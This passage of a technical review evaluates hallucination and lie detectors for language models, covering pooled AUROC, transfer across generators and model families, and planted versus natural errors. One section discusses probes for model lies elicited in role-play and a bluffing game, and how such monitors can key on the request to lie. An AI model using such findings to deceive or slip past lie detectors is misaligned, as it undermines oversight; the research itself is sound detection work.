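Changing the dataset had a larger effect. Without further training, the probes scored 0.837 to 0.943 on HaluEval's question answering, 0.682 to 0.804 on its dialogues and 0.643 to 0.704 on its summaries. RAGTruth contains no dialogue, which may explain the weaker dialogue scores. But it does contain summaries, and the probes still scored 0.10 to 0.17 lower on HaluEval's summaries than on RAGTruth's. The high question-answering scores are hard to interpret because HaluEval's errors are planted, its false answers tend to be longer than its true ones, and the length control covered only RAGTruth.

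Probes trained on a different task, answering questions without source documents, also did badly. They scored 0.642 to 0.723 on RAGTruth, despite having at least six times as many training examples. These probes also differed in layer, numerical precision and flexibility, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the task. Still, both results fit the matching view's prediction that a change of task or format matters more than a change of generator for a detector that reads a response alongside its evidence.

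### What pooling adds to a score

The 0.924 for the combined detector comes from a mixture of six generators with very different error rates. Pooling can give a detector that recognises only the author an AUROC of about 0.74. The table shows how, using 100 items from model A, which is wrong half the time, and 100 from model B, which is wrong a tenth of the time. The detector scores all of A's items above all of B's. The 60 false and 140 true items make 8,400 pairs:

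| False item by | True item by | Pairs | Which item scores higher? | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 2,500 | Tie | 1,250 |
| A | B | 4,500 | The false one | 4,500 |
| B | A | 500 | The true one | 0 |
| B | B | 900 | Tie | 450 |

The AUROC is 6,200/8,400, or 0.738. But the detector would not help a user who runs only one of the two models, because every pair within one model is a tie, which makes the AUROC 0.5.

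Rathmayr and colleagues also report results for each generator. The combined detector is the average of the probe and LettuceDetect.

| Generator | Responses with unsupported content | Probe | Combined detector | 95% interval for the combined detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.3% | 0.811 | 0.872 | 0.807–0.930 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.2% | 0.824 | 0.858 | 0.789–0.918 |
| Llama 2 70B | 38.0% | 0.865 | 0.904 | 0.871–0.934 |
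| Llama 2 13B | 46.0% | 0.916 | 0.934 | 0.908–0.957 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.2% | 0.842 | 0.875 | 0.841–0.906 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.8% | 0.886 | 0.931 | 0.906–0.953 |
| Average of the six | 34.9% | 0.857 | 0.896 | |
| All six pooled | 34.9% | 0.894 | 0.924 | 0.913–0.935 |

Pooling raises the combined detector's score by 0.028 and the probe's by 0.037. It could have distorted the scores more. Based on the error rates in the table, about 86% of the pairs in the pooled test compare responses from two different generators, and a detector that used only the generator's identity would score about 0.72. The combined detector's average of 0.896 shows that it does much more than identify generators.

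A gap of this size can still reverse a comparison between methods. LUMINA, an earlier detector based on internal signals, has a published score of 0.857 from separate tests on GPT-4 and ChatGPT. On GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 alone, the combined detector averages 0.865 and the probe 0.818, so Rathmayr and colleagues claim no improvement over LUMINA, even though the pooled score of 0.924 is well above LUMINA's.

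The probe scores lowest on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, even though it trained on responses from both, so unfamiliarity can't explain the low scores. The intervals are wide because only 42 of GPT-4's 450 test responses contained an error, but Obeso and colleagues also found lower scores on larger generators.

### Unfamiliar generators and harder errors

A detector may score lower on a new generator because it was not trained on that generator's text, or because the generator's errors are harder for any detector to catch. Adding the new generator's text to the training data should help with the first problem but may do little about the second.

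*Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect false answers to questions in Arabic. The detectors had at most 13 billion parameters and could not search for evidence. In one example, the question is what year the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University. He graduated from the University of Damascus, so a model's answer of "1945" counts as a hallucination. A detector that hasn't learned where he graduated can judge the answer by little except its style.

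The training answers came from five models, including Claude Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and two Arabic models. When the same five models answered new questions, the best AUROC was 0.7717. When two models absent from the training data answered new questions, the best was 0.7670. Different teams achieved these scores, so comparing them can hide a drop in individual systems' performance. Of the 11 systems evaluated on both tests, including four baselines from the organisers, nine scored lower on the unseen models, and the median change was a drop of 0.027.

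The size of that drop is uncertain. The test on unseen models had only 412 answers, so an AUROC near 0.77 has a margin of about 0.05 in either direction from sampling error alone, and two models may not represent others. The choice of questions made a much bigger difference. The system that scored 0.7717 had scored 0.9413 on development data from the same five models. That data mixed two datasets, while the test used only one, built around questions that tend to make models hallucinate.

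Itkin (2026), in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, used RAGTruth to test a detector that doesn't use activations. It computes 33 numbers for each word, such as whether the word appears in the source, whether an entailment model finds a contradiction in the sentence, and how improbable the word is according to a small language model, TinyLlama. A recurrent network, which processes words in sequence, then scores each word. When trained on five generators and tested on the sixth, the detector averaged 0.808 and scored lowest on GPT-4 (0.781). When trained on all six, it scored 0.840. The 0.840 was calculated on pooled results from all the generators, rather than by averaging their separate scores, so pooling may account for some of the difference.

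Itkin also found that some of the 33 numbers partly reflect the writing style of the model that produced the text. In answers to the same question, TinyLlama's uncertainty was 0.295 higher for hallucinated words than for correct ones when different models had written the two answers, but only 0.090 higher when one model had written both. Most of the first gap therefore came from differences between the models. The contradiction score showed the opposite pattern, differing by 0.002 between models and 0.052 within one model. A detector that relied mainly on TinyLlama's uncertainty would probably transfer worse to unseen models than one that relied on contradictions.

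In Itkin's tests, linear probes on the generator's own activations did worse than detectors using the 33 numbers, scoring 0.543 against 0.770 for Llama 2 7B and 0.574 against 0.833 for Mistral 7B. But these probes had 16,384 inputs and may have memorised their training data, as the Grounding Probe did before Rathmayr and colleagues limited its flexibility.

The clearest case of harder errors comes from mathematics. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector based on Qwen3-8B to mark the wrong parts of solutions by GPT-4o-mini. Four models labelled the training data and two others, GPT-5 and o3, labelled the test data, so the detector was less able to benefit from one labeller's habits than Obeso and colleagues' probes were.

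The detector's F1 was 64.55 on GPT-4o-mini's wrong solutions to a set of 500 problems, but 41.42 on Gemini 2.0 Flash's. When Min and colleagues added Gemini's solutions to other problems to the training data, F1 rose only to 42.47, so unfamiliarity with Gemini's solutions seems to explain about one point of the 23-point gap. Gemini's errors may be subtler, or they may occupy fewer tokens, which also lowers F1. The detector transferred well to Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen 2.5 7B.

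The same retraining helped far more with a new task, computer code, than with a new generator. With code examples added to the training data, F1 on one set of programming problems rose from 22.35 to 68.21 for Gemini's answers and from 49.37 to 73.61 for GPT-4o-mini's.

Summarisation researchers had met this problem earlier. In *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) combined nine collections of human judgments into a benchmark called AggreFact and grouped the summaries by the type of model that wrote them. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on correct and on incorrect summaries, which is 50% for guessing. QAFactEval, which checks summaries by generating questions and comparing answers, scored 80.3% on news summaries by older networks but 61.6% on summaries by newer models such as BART and T5.

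Tang and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each group, so a badly placed threshold is unlikely to be the main cause of the decline. They point out that the older networks made obvious errors, such as repetition. These networks also wrote about 70% of the test summaries in this part of the benchmark, so a single overall score would have hidden most of the decline. On XSum, another news dataset whose summaries depart further from the article's wording, QAFactEval instead scored higher on the newer models (65.9%) than on the older networks (60.5%). Newer generators are not always harder for detectors, but a detector's results on old generators can be badly out of date. The same may now be true of results on RAGTruth, whose generators date from 2023.

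### Choosing a threshold for a new model

Even if a detector ranks a new generator's responses as well as before, a lower base rate makes its alarms less reliable. Take a detector with 70% recall and a 10% false positive rate, close to the figures that Obeso and colleagues report for details in long answers. Suppose that both rates hold for whole responses from any generator. If π is the base rate, the share of alarms that are correct, known as precision, is

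precision = 0.7π / (0.7π + 0.1(1 − π))

The table applies this to 1,000 responses at two of RAGTruth's base rates and one made-up rate.

| Generator | Unsupported responses | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (55.8%) | 558 | 391 | 44 | 90% |
| GPT-4 (9.3%) | 93 | 65 | 91 | 42% |
| A model that errs 1% of the time | 10 | 7 | 99 | 7% |

To reach 90% precision on GPT-4 while still catching 70% of the errors, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.8%.

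The Grounding Probe's results show the same problem. At a threshold of 0.5, the best probe had an F1 of 0.763 on all six generators together but only about 0.40 on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. A lower base rate explains much of the drop, since the F1 of the detector in the example would fall from 0.74 at the pooled base rate to 0.52 at GPT-4's. The rest presumably comes from weaker ranking on these generators or a poorly placed threshold. The combined detector did better, with an F1 of 0.56 to 0.58.

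A threshold can also fail because a detector's scores shift on a new generator. In the competition that Alansari and colleagues ran, most systems' true-or-false classifications held up about as well as their rankings. One exception was the team Sense, whose AUROC fell from 0.746 on familiar generators to 0.720 on unseen ones, while its F1, averaged over true and false answers, fell from 62.4 to 48.3.

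A user who doesn't know a new model's error rate can estimate it from q, the share of responses that the detector flags. For the detector in the example,

π = (q − 0.1) / (0.7 − 0.1)

If the detector flags 15.6% of the responses, the estimate is 9.3%. This works only if recall and the false positive rate have not changed. If the false positive rate has risen to 12%, the detector will flag 17.4% of the same model's responses, and the estimate will be 12.3%.

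Choosing the threshold from a labelled sample is safer, but it takes more work as models improve. Collecting 50 unsupported responses requires labelling about 540 responses from a model that errs 9.3% of the time, or about 5,000 from a model that errs 1% of the time.

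## Can a detector built on one model's internal signals be moved to another?

An observer probe can judge any generator's text, but telling a lie from an honest mistake may require the generator's own activations or token probabilities. A developer who wants to use these signals has to label new examples and train a new detector for each new generator, or find a way to reuse the old one.

### Why copied weights fail

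Suppose that models A and B each represent a statement with two numbers, and that B's activations are A's turned by 90 degrees:

h_B = R h_A, where R turns (x, y) into (−y, x)

In A, the first number is 2 for a false statement and −2 for a true one. The second is 1 for formal wording and −1 for casual wording. A probe with weights w = (1, 0) uses only the first number, so it classifies all of A's statements correctly.

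| Statement | A's activations | B's activations | w on A | w copied to B | Rw on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, formal | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| False, casual | (2, −1) | (1, 2) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| True, formal | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| True, casual | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) | −2 | 1 | −2 |

The copied probe separates casual from formal wording on B, but it detects falsehood no better than chance (AUROC 0.5). B encodes truth as clearly as A does, but in its second number. The right weights for B are Rw = (0, 1), because rotating both w and h leaves their dot product unchanged, so (Rw)·(Rh) = w·h.

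If the rotation were 180 degrees, the copied probe would rank every statement backwards. Real activations have thousands of entries, and two random directions in that many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. With 4,096 entries, the typical cosine between them is about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so copied weights would pick up almost none of the signal.

Such a rotation is possible in real models. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running language models with less memory, relies on a theorem that a transformer's activations can be rotated between blocks without changing its output if the model's weights are adjusted to match. Someone could therefore make a rotated copy of a model that answers every prompt identically, and a probe trained on the original would probably fail on the copy. So if a probe's weights don't work on another model, that does not prove that the two models represent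 truth differently.

A detector can work unchanged on models derived from the one it was trained on. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applied a base model's probe for unsafe prompts to that model's successors. The probe still worked, even though the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated. Separately trained model families have no common starting point to keep their internal coordinates similar.

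### Three models of equal width

In the pilot study for CHORD, Deng and colleagues copied probes between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Ministral 3 8B. These models have activations of the same length, so the weights fit without conversion. The researchers drew up to 1,000 examples from each of seven benchmarks, covering factual questions, conversation, mathematics, code and the use of software tools, then trained on 20% and tested on the rest. They tried three kinds of probe: SAPLMA, Marks and Tegmark's difference of averages, and one designed to predict semantic entropy. Each kind worked well on the model it was trained on but scored close to 0.5 on the other two models.

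The pilot confirms that activations of equal length need not be comparable. It can't show whether the models share a signal, because a rotation between their activation spaces could alone produce the same scores. The text also differed, since each model read its own answers, but this probably matters less. Observer probes perform almost as well when another model writes the text, and *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) reports that probes can judge answers from another model family.

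A later test by Deng and colleagues also suggests that coordinates are the main problem. Ordinary trained detectors averaged 0.64 to 0.68 when the benchmark changed but the model stayed the same, and 0.50 to 0.52 when the model family changed. The comparison is approximate because the two tests used different training sets.

However, the models' activations differ by more than a rotation. For each of 5,000 questions, the researchers found the ten other questions with the most similar activations, then compared these lists between models. If the models differed only by a rotation, the lists would be identical, but they overlapped by only 3% to 11%, compared with 0.2% expected by chance. Some of the mismatch may be because the models wrote different answers.

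### Translating the weights

The way to test for a shared signal is to estimate how one model's coordinates correspond to the other's. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, had pairs of models read the same 12,800 passages from Wikipedia and fitted a linear map from B's activations to A's:

h_A ≈ M h_B + b

They used no true or false labels for this step. Substituting the map into the probe's score gives

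w_A·h_A ≈ (Mᵀw_A)·h_B + w_A·b

The last term is the same for every statement, so the new weights are Mᵀw_A. In the two-dimensional example, M undoes the rotation and Mᵀw_A equals Rw.

The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, and the probes classified pre-written true and false answers from TruthfulQA. A probe trained on the target model had an AUROC of about 0.96. Probes translated from another model kept 81% to 91% of the margin above 0.5, or an AUROC of about 0.87 to 0.92. When Sadeghi and Becker restricted the map to a rotation, the probes kept 80% to 93% of the margin. Since a map fitted on neutral text preserved most of the probes' performance, the difficulty of moving them comes mostly from differences between the models' internal coordinates.

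It is less clear whether the translated probes detect truth. Both models read the same supplied answers, and all the training and test statements came from TruthfulQA, where *PARALLAX* found that wording alone can reveal much about the label. The study that translated these probes also translated probes for positive and negative reviews, which kept 86% to 91% of their margin. A map can apparently translate a probe for anything that both models represent, including wording that merely correlates with the truth label.

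Fitting a good map can also take a lot of text. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), increasing the number of paired activations from about 5,000 to 76,000 raised the average AUROC of translated probes for five concepts from 0.763 to 0.873 on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The text doesn't need labels, so using more of it mainly requires more computation.

### One detector for models it has never read

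CHORD is an attempt to do without a separate map for each new model. It looks at how a model's activations relate to one another, in four steps:

1. It brings all activations to a common length by spreading their entries out evenly and filling the gaps with zeros.
2. It takes the activations of several answer tokens at several layers and cuts each into blocks. Each block becomes a node in a graph.
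3. For every pair of nodes, it computes how similar their contents are and how far apart they lie in layer, token and block.
4. A neural network updates each node using these relations, combines the nodes into one list of numbers and estimates the probability that the answer is correct.

Deng and colleagues train the detector on several source models at once. At each training step, they set aside one of these models as a stand-in for an unseen model and favour changes that also improve detection on the model set aside.

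Relations are a sensible place to look for a signal that transfers because rotation leaves distances unchanged. In the example above, the two formal statements are 4 apart in both models. But CHORD's nodes also contain the raw entries, and a rotation would mix entries from different blocks, so the design doesn't guarantee that the detector will transfer.

Results from an earlier, hand-built version suggest that stable distances between tokens are not the only thing that helps a detector transfer. This version used the distances only as weights for averaging the tokens' activations. A classifier trained on these weighted averages scored 0.62 to 0.67 on other models, compared with 0.47 to 0.52 for ordinary averages. A weighted average of rotated activations is itself rotated, so the stability of distances can't fully explain the gain. The classifier may have used a property such as the overall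 size of the activations.

For the main test, Deng and colleagues used eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Ministral families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They trained on two families and tested on the third.

| Detector | Average AUROC on the unseen family |
|---|---|
| CHORD | 0.804 |
| CHORD without setting a model aside in training | 0.727 |
| InterrogateLLM, the best method that needs no training | 0.715 |
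| CHORD without the attention to relations | 0.708 |
| Four ordinary trained detectors | 0.498 to 0.518 |

CHORD came first on all 56 combinations of model and benchmark. Its lead over InterrogateLLM, which checks whether the question can be reconstructed from the answer, was smallest on code (0.734 against 0.694). Without both of its main components, CHORD would have had little or no advantage over a method that needs no labels.

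This is the strongest evidence so far that a single detector can use the activations of an unfamiliar model family. But training and testing used the same benchmarks, so the detector could have relied on clues tied to them as well as any signal of error. For example, the labels count an explicit "I don't know" as truthful, so a detector could gain accuracy by recognising refusals, which are likely to look alike in every family. CHORD also scored 0.780 on an unseen benchmark with a familiar model, but Deng and colleagues caution that they did not test an unseen model and an unseen benchmark together.

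The comparison also left out observer probes, the most obvious alternative. Collecting the new generator's activations is worth the effort only if CHORD would do sufficiently better than a good observer probe on the same answers.

### Shared anchors

Relative representations are a simpler way to remove the coordinates. In Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, the idea is to choose a fixed set of examples, called anchors, and describe every other example by its similarity to them:

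r(h) = (cos(h, a₁), cos(h, a₂), …, cos(h, a_k))

Here a₁ to a_k are the same model's activations for the anchors, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers. The description always has k entries, however long the model's activations are.

Suppose two anchors have activations (1, 0) and (1, 1) in A. The false, formal statement at (2, 1) has cosines of 0.89 and 0.95 with them. In B, the statement moves to (−1, 2) and the anchors to (0, 1) and (−1, 1), but the cosines are still 0.89 and 0.95. A probe trained on these cosines in A would therefore work in B without changing its weights.

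Moschella and colleagues compared word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words, from FastText and Word2Vec, which had learned them from different text. For about 20,000 words that both contain, the average cosine similarity between a word's two embeddings was 0.01. When they instead described each word by its similarity to 300 anchor words, the average rose to 0.86.

Rotating, reflecting or rescaling all activations leaves the descriptions unchanged, but adding the same vector to every activation changes them because it changes the angles between activations. The method also works less well the more two models differ in which examples they represent as similar, and a small set of anchors may leave out information a detector needs.

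### Rift's transfer of lie probes

*Rift* applies this method to lies. Nyoma used 48 neutral prompts as anchors and had three small models (Qwen2.5 1.5B, Phi-3-mini 3.8B and SmolLM2 1.7B) answer questions about 24 facts, once honestly and once in a role-play that called for a false answer. Probes trained on one model's relative representations had a mean AUROC of 0.933 on the others, with a range of 0.87 to 0.98.

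Nyoma then added a bluffing game in which the model had to make a user believe something false. Probes trained on one model's lies in either the role-play or the bluffing game, then tested on a different model's lies in the other, averaged 0.821. The role-play's exact wording therefore can't explain all of the transfer.

The probes may also have relied on prompt length, because the honest prompts were shorter. Nyoma tested this by adding meaningless filler to the honest prompts until the lengths matched. Probes still transferred between Qwen and SmolLM2, with scores of 0.87 to 0.90, but several transfers involving Phi-3 failed or reversed. The Qwen probe's score on Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, which means it still separated the two groups but ranked them backwards. Nyoma treats the result as unresolved because filler affected Phi-3's activations unusually strongly. The result does show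 that a change unrelated to honesty can outweigh whatever the probe learned about lying.

Even with the lengths matched, every lie in these tests follows a prompt that calls for a false answer, and no honest answer does. A probe could therefore score perfectly by detecting the request to lie, without detecting whether the model complied. In another *Rift* test, also with lengths matched, a probe trained on one model's English lies scored 1.000 on the same model's lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. Detecting the request could also explain this result, because a request to lie keeps its meaning in translation.

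*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested this possibility on probes trained to separate honest from deceptive instructions. The experimenters inserted responses that gave no answer, so none was more of a lie than another, but the probes still identified which instruction had come before. On the model's own responses in a game, such probes did not rank actual lies consistently. These probes differed from *Rift*'s but had the same weakness in their training data.

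A better test would hold the instruction fixed and vary the honesty of the response. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes such a dataset. Each response either repeats or contradicts information in the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model), so the label cannot be predicted from the prompt alone. Until someone runs such a test across model families, *Rift* is good evidence that small models represent a request for deception in similar ways, but weak evidence that they represent lying in similar ways. Whether a probe would also catch kinds of lies it was not trained on is a separate question.

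### Reading token probabilities

Token probabilities avoid the problem of coordinates, since a probability of 0.6 for "Paris" refers to the same word in every model. Some companies that keep activations private do reveal the most probable tokens at each step. Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities*, point out that earlier detectors used the probabilities but ignored the tokens. Those detectors can't distinguish a model that splits its probability between "big" and "small" from one that splits it between "big" and "huge", although only the first split leaves the claim uncertain.

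The GURI detector takes the ten most probable tokens at each step, their probabilities, and the probability of the token the model chose. Models divide text into tokens differently, so GURI splits every candidate again with one shared tokenizer. It then gives each piece a fixed list of random numbers as an identifier, so the same string has the same identifier in every model. A small network combines each identifier with its probability, and a transformer reads the resulting sequence and judges the whole answer.

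Goldshtein and colleagues tested GURI on Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.2 3B and Ministral 3 8B. The models answered questions from HotpotQA and TriviaQA without supporting text, and questions from Natural Questions (NQ) with a relevant passage. The main baseline was LOS-Net, which uses the same probabilities as GURI but not the tokens. "Plain confidence" is a simple statistic, such as the average or lowest probability of the chosen tokens. The table gives average AUROC.

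| What changes after training | Number of tests | Plain confidence | LOS-Net | GURI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 0.602 | 0.735 | 0.799 |
| Model | 18 | 0.602 | 0.570 | 0.692 |
| Dataset, between HotpotQA and TriviaQA | 6 | 0.623 | 0.696 | 0.733 |
| Model and dataset, between HotpotQA and TriviaQA | 12 | 0.623 | 0.572 | 0.621 |
| Dataset, to or from NQ | 12 | 0.591 | 0.530 | 0.529 |
| Model and dataset, to or from NQ | 24 | 0.591 | 0.516 | 0.510 |

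When only the model changed, GURI beat the transferred LOS-Net and plain confidence, each in 17 of 18 tests. Access to the tokens clearly helps a detector transfer. Transfer still lowered scores by about 0.11 on average, and GURI beat a LOS-Net trained on the target model in only five of the 18 tests. On HotpotQA, the score was 0.497 for transfer from Ministral to Llama and 0.689 for the reverse.

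GURI lost its advantage when the dataset changed along with the model. Between HotpotQA and TriviaQA it only matched plain confidence, and in tests involving NQ it was close to guessing. Changing the dataset to or from NQ had this effect even when the model stayed the same. A supplied passage probably changes how a model's uncertainty relates to its errors, since the model can confidently copy a wrong name from the passage.

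The comparison is slightly unfair to GURI because Goldshtein and colleagues used labelled answers from the target model and dataset to choose the best of six confidence statistics, whereas GURI got no labels from the target. Even so, on this evidence, a user who can label a small sample from a new model and a new task has little reason to prefer the transferred detector.

The labels are also crude. An answer counted as correct if the reference answer appeared anywhere in 100 tokens of output, even after the model had signalled that it was finished. A refusal usually counted as a hallucination, whereas CHORD's labels count it as truthful. This difference alone would make a detector less accurate when moved from one study to the other.

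GURI also outperformed LOS-Net on the closed model GPT-4.1, averaging 0.718 against 0.674, but both detectors were trained on GPT-4.1's own answers, and the transfer tests covered only the three open models. GURI rescaled those models' probabilities using the full vocabulary, which GPT-4.1's interface does not provide, so a detector trained on open models might need changes before it could run on a closed one.

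### What two models have to share

Each approach replaces the missing common coordinates with something else, and each has different requirements.

| Approach | What must be the same in both models | What a developer needs from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment map | A roughly linear correspondence between activations | Activations for thousands of unlabelled texts that the old model has also read |
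| Relative representations | The angles between examples and anchors | Activations for the anchors and for each response |
| CHORD | Patterns within the activations that accompany errors | Activations for each response |
| Token probabilities | The link between a model's hesitation and its errors | The most probable tokens and their probabilities |

GURI's results show that a new model may meet the condition in the middle column on one task and fail it on another. A developer therefore needs some labelled answers from the new model to test whether a transferred detector works, even if the transfer itself requires none.

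For ordinary factual errors, using an observer is usually simpler than moving a detector. Moving one is most useful for lies, but the evidence is most limited there, since *Rift* covers only three small models and lies they produced on request.

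## Do detectors trained on planted errors catch natural ones?

Training a detector takes hundreds or thousands of labelled falsehoods, and natural ones can be slow to collect. In *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026), two experts checked 1,161 reviews of machine-learning papers against the papers and found false or unsupported claims in only 20. At that rate, collecting 500 such reviews would mean checking about 29,000. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) lists the usual reasons for planting errors instead: natural ones are infrequent, unpredictable, different across models and expensive to annotate. Planted errors also come already labelled, because whoever planted them knows which words changed.

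### Ways to plant an error

The simplest methods edit a true sentence by rule. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (Goyal and Durrett, 2021) illustrates several of them with a one-sentence news summary: "Apple has been accused of misleading customers over its new iPad 3.0 version." The first four rows of the table are adapted from the paper's examples. The last three are invented examples of other methods applied to the same sentence.

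| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Swap an entity | "… over its new iPhone 3.0 version" |
| Change a number | "… over its new iPad 10 version" |
| Swap a pronoun | "… over her new iPad 3.0 version" |
| Add a negation | "Apple has not been accused …" |
| Take a low-ranked paraphrase | "Customers have sued Apple over its new iPad 3.0 version" |
| Edit the source | The summary stays the same, but the article now says the complaints concern the iPhone |
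| Instruct a model to fabricate | "Apple has paid a fine for misleading customers over its new iPad 3.0 version" |

In the first four rows, a program changes only a word or two of a human-written sentence. Some of the resulting mistakes are ones a capable model would hardly ever make, such as calling a company "her".

The paraphrase comes from a model that ranks several rewordings of the true summary. The method uses the tenth-ranked one, which is more likely than the first to have changed the meaning, and labels any new information in it false. The model wasn't asked to make errors, so the ones it makes are closer to natural mistakes. But they come from rewording one sentence rather than summarising an article.

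CH-Wang and colleagues, who edited the source in the Elvis example, also edited the attribute lists from which people had written short restaurant descriptions. One description mentions "Clowns pub", and the researchers deleted the entry listing Clowns as a pub. In other cases they replaced an attribute with a value from elsewhere in the dataset. A probe trained on this data uses activations from sentences that people wrote, and none of the errors were made by a model.

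Instructing a model to fabricate is the most flexible method. In *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection*, Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) gave a model a persona, a description of one error pattern and an example. The model wrote three false responses and scored them for how false and how plausible they were, and the researchers kept the best. Lin and colleagues had a model rewrite single sentences in human-written reviews to add a specified type of error to each. A second check discarded any rewrite that kept the original meaning. Because the model doing the rewriting is given the correct sentence, its behaviour is closer to lying on instruction than to making a mistake.

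Natural errors often differ in form from planted ones. Goyal and Durrett cite a summary that puts two Delaware boys in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands". The boys were in hospital after a trip to the islands, and the summariser had merged the two facts into one phrase. Natural outputs can also contain several interacting errors, as *OptArgus* (2026) notes in its study of models that turn written problems into mathematical optimisation programs, whereas its planted benchmark uses controlled single errors.

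### The early evidence

Goyal and Durrett tested whether detectors trained on planted errors catch natural ones, using two collections of news articles with summaries. The summaries in CNN/Daily Mail stay close to the article's wording. XSum uses the first sentence of a BBC article as the summary of the rest, and that sentence often contains information missing from the rest.

They first sorted the errors by type. On XSum, 60% of the errors by the summariser BART introduced new information, and the other 40% misrepresented what the article said. Only 14% of the CNN/Daily Mail summaries contained an error, and most of these errors garbled an event, like the one about the Delaware boys. Almost all the event errors created by the rule-based edits were pronoun swaps.

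They then trained detectors on 40,000 to 50,000 examples with planted errors from each collection and tested them on summaries that people had labelled. For comparison, they trained detectors on 2,000 labelled XSum summaries. The table gives balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 50%.

| Training data | Planted errors held out from training | Natural errors, CNN/Daily Mail | Natural errors, XSum |
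|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors from the same collection | over 90% | 64% to 77% | 51% to 54% |
| 2,000 labelled XSum summaries | not reported | 56% at best | 66% to 79% |

On XSum, detectors trained on planted errors performed close to chance. Detectors trained on a much smaller set of natural errors did far better, especially when the labels showed which words were wrong, not just which summaries.

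Planting may not fully explain the poor XSum result. The method treats every reference summary as true before editing it, but earlier researchers had found unsupported content in about 75% of XSum's references. The training data therefore included many invented details labelled as correct, and most of BART's errors were invented details. Better references would probably have raised the score. This problem is less likely to explain the drop on CNN/Daily Mail, where the references are more reliable.

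In the CNN/Daily Mail column, planted errors from the same collection were better training data than natural errors of a different type from XSum. The best detector trained on the planted errors scored 76.7%, while the best one trained on the natural errors scored 55.9%. The matching view would predict this result.

Goyal and Durrett also found that, as training went on, the detector's accuracy on planted errors stayed steady while its accuracy on natural ones swung up and down. A developer who has only planted errors to test on therefore can't tell which version of the detector to keep.

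CH-Wang and colleagues ran a similar comparison with probes on Llama 2 13B. They collected natural errors in news summaries, dialogue based on a supplied fact, and restaurant descriptions. For each task, they also used planted errors, made by editing either the response or the source. The table gives F1 for whole responses. The last column gives the F1 from flagging responses at random, at the rate that maximizes F1.

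| Task | Planted to planted | Planted to natural | Natural to natural | Coin on natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Dialogue | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

A score of 0.83 on dialogue is only 0.04 above random flagging (the coin), which scores 0.79 because 70% of the natural dialogue responses contained an error. A probe trained on planted errors kept about 70% of the in-domain advantage over random flagging on news summaries, about a quarter on dialogue and none on restaurant descriptions.

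The restaurant result is surprising because the planted and natural errors seem similar. Llama 2 tended to add details that were not in the list, such as a riverside location, and deleting entries from the list also leaves descriptions with unlisted details. The detector may have failed because people wrote all the training descriptions, while Llama 2 wrote all the test descriptions. The experiment changed both the origin of the errors and the writer of the text, so the drop can't be attributed to either one alone. F1 also depends on a threshold, and one that suited the planted data may not have suited the natural data.

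Transfer in the opposite direction was better on two of the tasks. Probes trained on natural errors scored 0.90 on planted errors in dialogue and 0.94 in restaurant descriptions, only 0.05 below probes trained on planted errors. But they scored 0.17 on news summaries. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that differences in annotation instructions may have contributed to the low score, since the summaries with planted errors came from another team's dataset.

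The errors in this experiment were also only partly natural. The researchers chose the number of examples in Llama 2's prompts to balance correct and incorrect responses, so the error rates don't measure how often the model would err in ordinary use.

In their meta-study of hallucination benchmarks, Belikova and Rykov argue that each way of obtaining errors produces its own mixture of error types. Ordinary outputs are closest to what a deployed detector will see, but nobody can control how many errors they contain. Provoked errors over-represent whatever provoked them. HaluEval-Wild, for example, selects real user queries likely to make a model fail. Planted errors may carry traces of the procedure used to plant them, so Belikova and Rykov warn that scores on them may not transfer to natural errors. They base this warning on how the benchmarks are built and did not test transfer themselves.

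Their one experiment points to another difference between planted and natural errors. They took 154 model outputs in which several people had marked the hallucinated words, and scored each person's marks against the majority of the others. The average F1 was 0.288 when only exact matches counted. People often agree that a passage is wrong but not on where the error starts and ends. A planted error has one correct boundary, which a detector can learn to find. Lin and colleagues' best detector had an exact-match F1 of 0.86 on their planted errors, which would be hard to reach on errors whose boundaries people dispute.

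### When another model plants the errors

Some researchers test a detector on errors planted by a model that contributed nothing to its training data. This test is useful, but it doesn't show whether the detector catches natural errors. Suppose Qwen plants the training errors and Llama plants the test errors, both following the same instructions. A detector that had learned the phrases Qwen tends to use would fail, but one that had learned to recognise sentences rewritten by a model on instruction would pass, because Llama's sentences were produced that way too.

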